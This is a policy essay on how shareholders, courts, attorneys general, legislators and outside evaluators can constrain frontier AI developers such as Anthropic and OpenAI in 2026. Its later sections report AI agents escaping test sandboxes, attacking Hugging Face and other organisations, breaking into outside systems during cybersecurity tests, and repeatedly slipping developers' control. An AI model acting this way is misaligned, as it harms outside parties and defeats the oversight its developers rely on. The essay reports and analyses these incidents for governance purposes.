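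Shareholders who reach the threshold must still meet the usual conditions for derivative suits, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*. They must have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, so nobody can buy shares afterwards to challenge it. They must also ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless because too many directors are compromised.

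Directors then have a strong defence. Under Delaware law they meet the balancing duty if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose Anthropic's board releases a model against its safety staff's advice. If the minutes show that directors heard the advice, discussed it and decided the revenue would pay for more safety research, a judge would almost certainly let the decision stand, even if most AI researchers thought it reckless. The duty does not rank the three interests, so directors can defend either moving cautiously or moving fast.

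The duty does more to protect directors than to constrain them. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they distrusted him. A public benefit corporation's board could have considered more than the price. Anthropic's board therefore has legal cover if it wants to delay a model, but little to fear from shareholders if it does not. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and provide little guidance.

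A board that never looked at a serious danger would be more exposed to shareholder lawsuits. Directors of any Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to monitor its central risks, and shareholders sued Boeing's directors for breaching this duty after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A judge let the case proceed in September 2021, and the directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and create an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

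The remedy came about three years after the first crash, and it may not have been enough, since a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Still, New York State's pension fund was one of the lead plaintiffs, which shows that an institution that cannot outvote management can win changes to how a board oversees safety, though in this case only after people had died.

### Putting safety to a vote

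Federal rules let a shareholder put a proposal on the ballot after holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. The one-year option takes 302 shares at the offering price. Someone who bought them when Anthropic listed would qualify in November 2027, in time for an annual meeting in 2028, so the first vote would come about a year and a half after the listing. Investors who held voting shares before the listing may be able to act sooner.

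Companies have gained more freedom to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025, SEC staff withdrew guidance that had helped proposals on broad social issues reach a vote. In November 2025, they said they would stop giving substantive answers to most company requests to exclude proposals during the proxy season then beginning. Companies had usually asked the staff before excluding a proposal. Without that review, a shareholder who objected to an exclusion might have to go to court over a proposal that is only advisory.

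Texas permits much higher barriers to shareholder proposals. Gadget Review's *Zero Recourse* gives the threshold there as $1 million of stock or a 3% stake. Even $1 million is 500 times the federal minimum.

Shareholders at the large technology companies have already voted on AI. None of these proposals passed:

| Company and meeting | What shareholders asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 21% |
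| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | About 10% |

Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the total vote at Meta, so the proposal there won more than two fifths of everyone else's votes. Anthropic's founders also have about 61% of general votes when their personal shares are included. If every other shareholder at Anthropic backed a safety proposal, it would still get only about 39%. But according to Legal 500, if the founders cannot agree, the votes attached to their special share are cast in proportion to everyone else's, so a split among them could let public shareholders decide.

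A losing vote can still embarrass a company into acting, but it's hard to find a clear case in AI. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21% of votes went to the misinformation proposal, but it had already promised a yearly report in July 2023. The proposals also asked only for reports on misinformation or data. A request to delay a dangerous model would cost the company far more and probably win less support.

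### Whether listed companies behave better

Studies of other industries give little reason to expect a listing to make a company more careful. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared US companies' greenhouse gas emissions between 2007 and 2016 in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). After accounting for industry, location, year and company characteristics, they found that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or incur environmental penalties. Companies owned by private equity and similar investors were no better than listed ones.

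Pollution is a reasonable comparison because outsiders bear most of the harm, as they would with a dangerous model. But the study shows only a correlation, and owners who care about their neighbours may be more inclined to stay private. Anthropic has also had outside investors since its first funding round, so it was never independent in this sense and is more like the group for which Shive and Forster found no difference. Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership polluted less. This is some evidence that oversight helps, although funds may also prefer to buy cleaner companies.

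Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) comes closer to isolating the effect of a listing. It compares roughly 1,500 companies that completed an offering with about 300 that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies withdraw for many reasons, so the paper uses Nasdaq movements in the two months after filing. A market fall can stop an offering even if nothing is wrong with the company, which makes the comparison more like an experiment.

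Going public lowered the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not fall. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed became less productive, and the companies made up some of the loss by hiring new people and buying other firms.

The departures are probably the most relevant finding for frontier developers. Safety researchers who can sell their shares no longer need the salary, and some may leave just as the company comes under new pressure. Others may feel freer to speak up. The 40% figure doesn't apply to frontier developers, because patents are a poor measure of AI research, the companies in the study filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and few of them had nearly as much cash as Anthropic.

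### Pressure to move faster

Listed companies also have to meet expectations every quarter. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target.

Safety research is the kind of spending they had in mind. If the safety share that Anthropic measured in July held for the first half of 2026, safety compute cost about $180 million a quarter. Anthropic's operating income in the second quarter was $1.0 billion, so halving safety compute would have raised it by about 9%. The accounts do not list safety separately, so shareholders would see the higher profit but could not tell that it came from cutting safety compute.

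The timing of share sales adds to the temptation to withhold bad news. Insiders usually can't sell until 180 days after a listing. Legal 500 reports that Anthropic instead lifts this restriction in stages, with the larger stages tied to earnings announcements, and that the founders can sell some shares after the first-quarter results. Around these dates, bad news about a model would be especially expensive for the people who decide whether to publish it.

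Anthropic was loosening some safeguards shortly before it filed publicly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that updated Fable and Mythos models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic made the changes after customers complained about refusals of legitimate requests.

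This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that investors made Anthropic less safe. Blocking a nurse's question about drug doses protects nobody, and Anthropic may have learned to identify harmful requests more accurately. The complaints came from customers, who would have complained to a private company too. OpenAI was also preparing to list, and the same week it limited its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

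There is little evidence from after the listing because Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks. Demand in the offering was too strong for investors to insist on either speed or caution. *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026) reports Deutsche Bank's view that listings will bring AI companies both more money and more accountability. The accountability is mostly for revenue, which investors can see every quarter.

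A better test will come when growth disappoints. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors check whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, similarly asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails if Chinese models answer questions that theirs refuse.

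### Audited safety controls

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wants to use securities law to make safety more visible. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, Zhang starts from four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Investigators traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and to badly configured test environments. Securities regulators have experience with organisational failures like these.

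Zhang proposes checking critical AI safety controls the way the Sarbanes-Oxley Act checks financial controls. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, such as rules that stop one person from both approving and making a payment. At many companies, an independent auditor must check the assessment. Under Zhang's proposal, managers would assess their safety controls, outside auditors would check them regularly, and regulators would investigate any serious weakness.

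An auditor could check many things without settling any deep question about alignment, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised before release, whether an agent in a test environment can reach the internet, who can override a failed evaluation, and whether anyone has done so. If chief executives had to sign the answers, as they already sign the accounts, they would have a personal reason to ask these questions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That committee could oversee this work as an audit committee oversees the accounts.

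Experience with financial controls suggests some caution. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber found that only a minority of companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls had admitted the weakness while the errors were happening. Accountants agree on what correct accounts look like, but nobody has an equivalent standard for a safe frontier model, and a company can follow every procedure and still train a model that hides its aims from its testers. Audits would be much better at catching carelessness than a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

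Auditors would also need people who understand frontier models, and such people are scarce. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion over five years on capacity for independent assessment, which would help. But assessors who depend on a developer's money may hesitate to fail it. Congress tried to reduce the same problem among accountants by limiting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

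A rule like Sarbanes-Oxley's for safety controls would take a long time to take effect. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about eight months after Enron collapsed, and the first large companies had to comply with its financial controls rule more than two years after that. Newly listed companies also get a grace period, so Anthropic will not have to report on even its financial controls until its second annual report, in early 2028. A safety rule would be harder to pass, because the Trump administration opposes mandatory safety testing and there has been no AI scandal on the scale of Enron.

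Zhang hopes that investors will support these rules, because ordinary people's pensions will depend on AI companies avoiding disasters. But those pensions will also depend on the companies' growth, so savers could just as easily oppose a rule that slowed it. Savers have the strongest interest in preventing accidents that would ruin one company and leave the rest of their portfolio intact.

The rule would also not cover private developers, including OpenAI until it lists. It would cover Google DeepMind through Alphabet, but only if regulators dropped the usual test of what matters to investors, because a failure that would ruin a smaller lab might barely affect Alphabet's accounts. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring the audits for every developer above a certain size, public or private.

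## What governments and courts can require, and when

A government can impose safety rules on every large developer, including those that never sell shares to the public. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when governments act in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his account, a "policy window" opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The three mostly develop separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. Political will rises and falls with elections, lobbying and public opinion.

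Such windows usually close quickly, because attention moves on, a key official leaves, or lawmakers pass something and feel they have dealt with the matter. But they can reopen. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of the tech industry's objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom then convened experts to propose something better. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how their recommendations went into a second bill, SB 53, in July 2025. Newsom signed it that September, a year after the veto.

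Some windows close permanently, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. Political windows may open several times before such an event, so a campaigner who loses a vote in 2026 can try again in 2028. Anyone who expects the irreversible event in 2027 can't count on that second attempt.

### The permission OpenAI needed

A government has unusual leverage when a company needs its permission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise its charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to stop it from restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while a separate nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

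Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Negotiations continued until late October, when both attorneys general agreed not to object.

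The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI contains several terms on safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings.
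- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

On paper, the first term is stricter than anything that binds Anthropic's directors, who may weigh safety against profit.

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's restructuring with its first plan because that plan was public, but they cannot make the same comparison for Anthropic's share structure. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The restructuring is the clearest case so far of outsiders changing who controls a frontier developer.

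The attorneys general restored only some of the nonprofit's earlier powers. It used to control the management of the whole business and now has a say mainly over safety decisions and the choice of directors. The duty to put the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI no longer promises that the nonprofit will govern artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Two thirds of the company's shareholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. California's agreement sets no standard for how safe a model must be and no minimum share of compute for safety research.

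The same people also sit on both boards, with one exception when the deal closed and at least two a year later, so they would have to overrule themselves. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. A committee that can stop a release is worth having, but how much it helps depends on whether its members would block a product their colleagues want to sell.

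### Who pressed the attorneys general

Unions, nonprofits and corporate rivals all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), ten days after conceding that the nonprofit would stay in control.

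OpenAI also had leverage over California. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025) reports that the company spent months presenting itself as central to the state's economy, with an implied threat to leave if Attorney General Bonta blocked its recapitalization plan. San Francisco's mayor called Bonta to stress how much the city wanted OpenAI to stay. Bonta was prepared to sue, but settled after winning advance notice of major changes and guarantees of the nonprofit board's independence. The state was bargaining for jobs as well as safety. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the concessions, alongside safety.

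The campaigners could not have blocked the deal themselves, and it's hard to say how much they added to what the attorneys general would have demanded anyway. They probably made it harder for Bonta to approve the first plan quietly. Others could try to repeat this by finding an official whose consent a developer needs and bringing that official a detailed list of demands before the decision.

### Whether the terms could change before OpenAI lists

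California Attorney General Rob Bonta could threaten to withhold consent only before OpenAI restructured. Since then, his office has had to rely on enforcing the agreed terms. OpenAI must give the office at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. The notice requirement does not let the office block these changes, but three weeks may be long enough to ask a court to intervene.

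Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks OpenAI may ask to modify its agreement with California if the company's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price, Gioino reported. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so a request for changes would give Bonta or his successor a second chance to bargain. The state could ask for more directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, or for a public definition of the safety committee's powers, which rest partly on an unpublished document.

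OpenAI doesn't appear to need the state's consent for a listing that leaves the nonprofit's rights intact. The nonprofit would have to approve any special shares that let OpenAI's leaders choose directors, as Anthropic's founders can for some seats. A charter amendment that took away the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors would also require the 21 days' notice.

OpenAI would now be negotiating with states that are investigating or suing it. Four days after OpenAI sent regulators its draft prospectus in June 2026, 42 attorneys general served it with a subpoena about its business practices and effects on users, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). A prospectus has to describe significant legal disputes, so OpenAI has a reason to settle some of them before it goes public.

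### Suing under older laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than frontier AI.

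The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

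The lawsuit came quickly, four months after the incident, and didn't require new legislation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. But OpenAI can contest the case and appeal, so an order could be years away. OpenAI added safeguards before the suit was filed, so the suit itself didn't cause them, although the threat of legal action may have contributed.

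The case also raises doubts about the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. A year later, the state alleges that the company answered subpoenas about the attacks with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, the quarterly meetings gave the state access to executives but not the facts it needed most.

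Private groups can go to court too. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to suspend further AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav. They are asking for much more than Bonta is, with less legal authority, and a judge would probably be far more willing to order one company to fix its test environments than to suspend development at four.

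### Laws that apply to every large developer

A standing law does not depend on a company needing a favour. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws aimed at the most capable models:

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | From proposal to force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2025 to January 2026 | In force |
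| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | March 2025 to January 2027 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | April 2021 to August 2025 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

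California's law took effect just under a year after the bill was introduced, or almost two years counting from SB 1047. The European Union took more than four years to bring its duties into force, and it could not impose fines for another year. Its first draft, from 2021, did not cover general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. If a campaign for a new law started today and the law passed at the first attempt, it would probably take effect between late 2027 and 2031.

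The European rules took longest but are the strongest. Anthropic earned roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a fine of 3% of that would be about $1 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that California's law does not provide.

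Lobbying weakened both American laws. New York's original bill had maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California lawmakers diluted SB 53 under pressure from the tech industry. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law requires none.

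Illinois then revived the audit requirement that California had abandoned. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires independent audits every year from January 2028, two years earlier than California's version would have. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, safety advocates and parts of the industry both supported the law. Because the same few companies operate in every state, campaigners who lost in California got much of what they wanted through Illinois, which shows that a window for influence can reopen in another state.

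### How SB 53 makes promises enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer breaks its framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

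Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test each new model before release. If the company then skips a test, it violates SB 53 by breaking its promise, even though the law itself doesn't require such tests.

The weakness is that companies write their own promises. A developer that pledges to "consider" outside testing takes on less legal risk than one that pledges to do it, so companies may have a legal incentive to word their promises vaguely. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under competitive pressure, it could lower its standard and then release the model without breaking the law. Journalists and campaigners can at least compare the versions, and the legally required yearly review gives them a regular occasion to press for firmer wording.

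Penalties this small would not deter a large company by themselves. A court finding that a company broke its framework could cost it more, for instance by helping investors who sue because they say they relied on its safety claims. Only the attorney general can enforce the framework, though, so the law's strength will depend on how willing that office is to use it.

SB 53 also covers models that developers never release. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These summaries give the state some information even if developers stop releasing their best systems.

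Its reporting rules have a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a model's break-in at another company may not count unless the incident meets another part of the definition, for example because the model deceived its developer to get around safety controls. In September OpenAI's Lehane called for a duty to notify organisations whose systems a model breaches during testing. Lawmakers could probably add this duty quickly, because the problem is recent and at least one developer has asked for it.

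### The contest in Washington

A single federal law could replace all of these state laws with something stronger or weaker. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump discouraged states from regulating AI and told the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

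Other attempts to override state AI laws have met resistance from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. The Federal Communications Commission then explored whether it could override them on its own authority. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). States defend their authority for reasons that have little to do with AI, so safety campaigners already have allies in these disputes.

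The administration has not been consistent. By June 2026, a White House dispute over who should regulate AI had stalled federal policy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed a new executive order as a small step towards a greater government role.

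Amodei wanted Congress to go much further. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. The testers would be either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

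The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress looks weaker than that. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Testing might reveal a serious danger well before anyone could prove it was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

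Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress. A weak federal law could leave them worse off than no federal law. In Kingdon's terms, if Congress passes a modest law, many members will feel they have dealt with AI, and the next window may take years to open. If that law also overrides state laws, campaigners will lose the places where they have been winning.

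Campaign money makes legislators more cautious about stricter rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Even if Bores's opponents changed few votes, other legislators would have noticed that sponsoring a safety bill can draw well-funded opposition. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

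Developers and their backers are therefore funding both sides of the argument. Campaigners who rely on Anthropic's money may find it hard to oppose its bill.

### Britain's proposed compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

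The compact is still a proposal, and G20 agreements are not usually legally binding. Governments would have to turn it into national rules, which would take more time on top of the diplomacy. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September. If the talks take a long time, Britain could have neither for a while. But the compact could give other governments a ready proposal the next time an accident creates the political will to act.

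### Acting now or preparing to act later

In September, amid wider calls to slow down, OpenAI argued that governments should act during the present window. Lehane wrote that waiting too long was now a greater risk than a flawed first step, and urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, but members can reintroduce them the next day, so this window can reopen after it closes.

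OpenAI's urgency is fairly new. Lehane writes that the company has supported SB 53, but Broadband Breakfast had counted it among the companies with concerns about the bill. He also says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to back some California bills it had not previously endorsed. This change of mind may be sincere, but a company preparing to go public also has reasons to want one predictable national rule, especially one it helped to write.

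Winter and Bullock, by contrast, would leave most detailed rules for later. For now they want reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure ways for governments to share information, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these steps to place a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost.

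The two positions are closer than they sound, since much of SB 53 fits Winter and Bullock's list and OpenAI also supports the law. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, describes it as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

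Views differ on whether governments should already require particular tests and be able to stop a model that fails them. Detailed rules written now could make the wrong test a legal requirement. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that biological and autonomy risks might come but not what form they would take, so it supported transparency first. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules, and worried that governments were at least a year behind.

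The main difficulty for Winter and Bullock is political. A well-staffed agency can recognise a dangerous model, but it can't stop one without legal power. Legislators who grant that power now must overcome much the same opposition that detailed rules face, but if they wait until the danger is obvious, the agency may get it too late. A workable compromise might be to grant the power now but allow its use only after specified findings, with officials able to update the tests. Companies would face few new burdens until a model crossed a threshold, and the government would not need a second policy window once the danger was obvious.

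### When the government wants fewer limits

Government power over developers does not always favour caution, as the US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic shows. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline. When the deadline passed, it carried out its threat to declare the company a supply chain risk.

The department used purchasing powers it already had and acted within days of its ultimatum, while Congress and the state legislatures take a year or more to impose a safety rule. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day, although it said the deal kept limits similar to Anthropic's. Finding another supplier when one refuses is much easier than getting every company to meet the same standard, as a regulator tries to do.

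The dispute is a reason to design carefully the powers that Winter and Bullock recommend. An agency that can inspect unreleased models and delay their release could use that power to demand safer models or to punish a company for refusing military work. Amodei's proposal, published four months after the designation, would allow models to be blocked only for the four named dangers and would add protections against political favouritism. Courts can also act as a check, but they are slow. The September appeals ruling came seven months after the designation.

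## Outside evaluators, staff protest and public pressure

Laws and lawsuits usually take months or years to change what a developer does. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed some of their practices within weeks of a security breach, a staff petition, a widely reported resignation and a surge in press attention. Both companies made the same promise on the same day and kept it to different degrees. These months therefore offer rare evidence of what pressure can achieve without a new law.

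### From the July breach to the September promises

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems.

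The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, senior people seem to have signed at a much higher rate than staff as a whole. Because company leaders signed it, the letter puts more pressure on governments than on the companies.

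In August OpenAI slowed work on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that training paused for just over two weeks. In mid-September the company's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

Around September 9, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

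On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had become convinced of this because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

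He did not propose to halt training. Developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
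3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Today's models show many of the failures that researchers need to fix, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay won by outsiders in 2023 would have improved safety less than the same delay would now. This counts against the idea that earlier influence is always better, although an inspection agency founded in 2023 would have been very useful by 2026.

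Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology.

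The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, were both hostile to a slowdown. President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Later in September, Trump met the heads of the main AI companies. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed a document pledging to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the document as a signal that there will be no regulation for now. The pledges spread the idea of outside evaluation to companies that had not volunteered for it, but they also gave the administration a reason to take no further action.

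### What the companies had done by December

| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | Six METR staff work inside the company; its other evaluators have less access |
| OpenAI: the same | Four organisations have agreements, each for a limited task |
| Amodei and Altman: slow the pace of progress | Both companies released stronger models in November |
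| Amodei: limits agreed among developers in democracies | No public agreement on pace |
| Amodei: coordination with authoritarian governments | Trump and Xi had rejected the idea |

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

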